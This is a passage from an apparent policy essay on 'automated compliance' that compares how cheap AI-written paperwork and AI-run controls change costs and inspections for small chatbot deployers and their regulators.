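O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply, including tests, incident monitoring, staff training and reports to regulators, which they call *automated compliance*. They suggest that legislators could write laws that take effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying below a set level, which would protect small firms from rules they can't yet afford. They also suggest that a firm's use of such tools could count as evidence that it complies.

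They distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. For small deployers this distinction is crucial, because AI can write a policy more easily than it can replace a trained person at three in the morning. Suppose the chatbot firm spends $5,000 a year on paperwork and $20,000 on the control, and AI cuts the cost of paperwork by 90%:

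| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with paperwork and a working control | $25,000 | $20,500 |
| Firm with paperwork only | $5,000 | $500 |

When the price of a policy document falls from $5,000 to $500, the honest firm saves 18% and the paper-only firm saves 90%. Skipping the control still saves $20,000, so a founder weighing the costs has no new reason to skip it. But more firms can now afford the document. At the old price, many firms with no control had no policy either, and customers could see that. Now all of these firms can have a policy tailored to their business, without the copied sentences that used to show it was a template.

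AI could also reduce the cost of the control. It could send a test message every night, detect when alerts stop, or separate urgent conversations from harmless ones so that one reviewer can cover several firms. These uses would help small deployers far more than a better policy would, and they leave records that an inspector can check. The suggestion that automated tools could serve as evidence of compliance is sound for these tools, but not for software that writes the documents.

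Regulators can automate too. If software could run the half-hour outside tests in the combined plan as well as people do, the regulator would save 500 hours, enough for 25 more live tests. If it chose the firms for those tests at random, it would find about 43 paper-only programmes instead of about 36.
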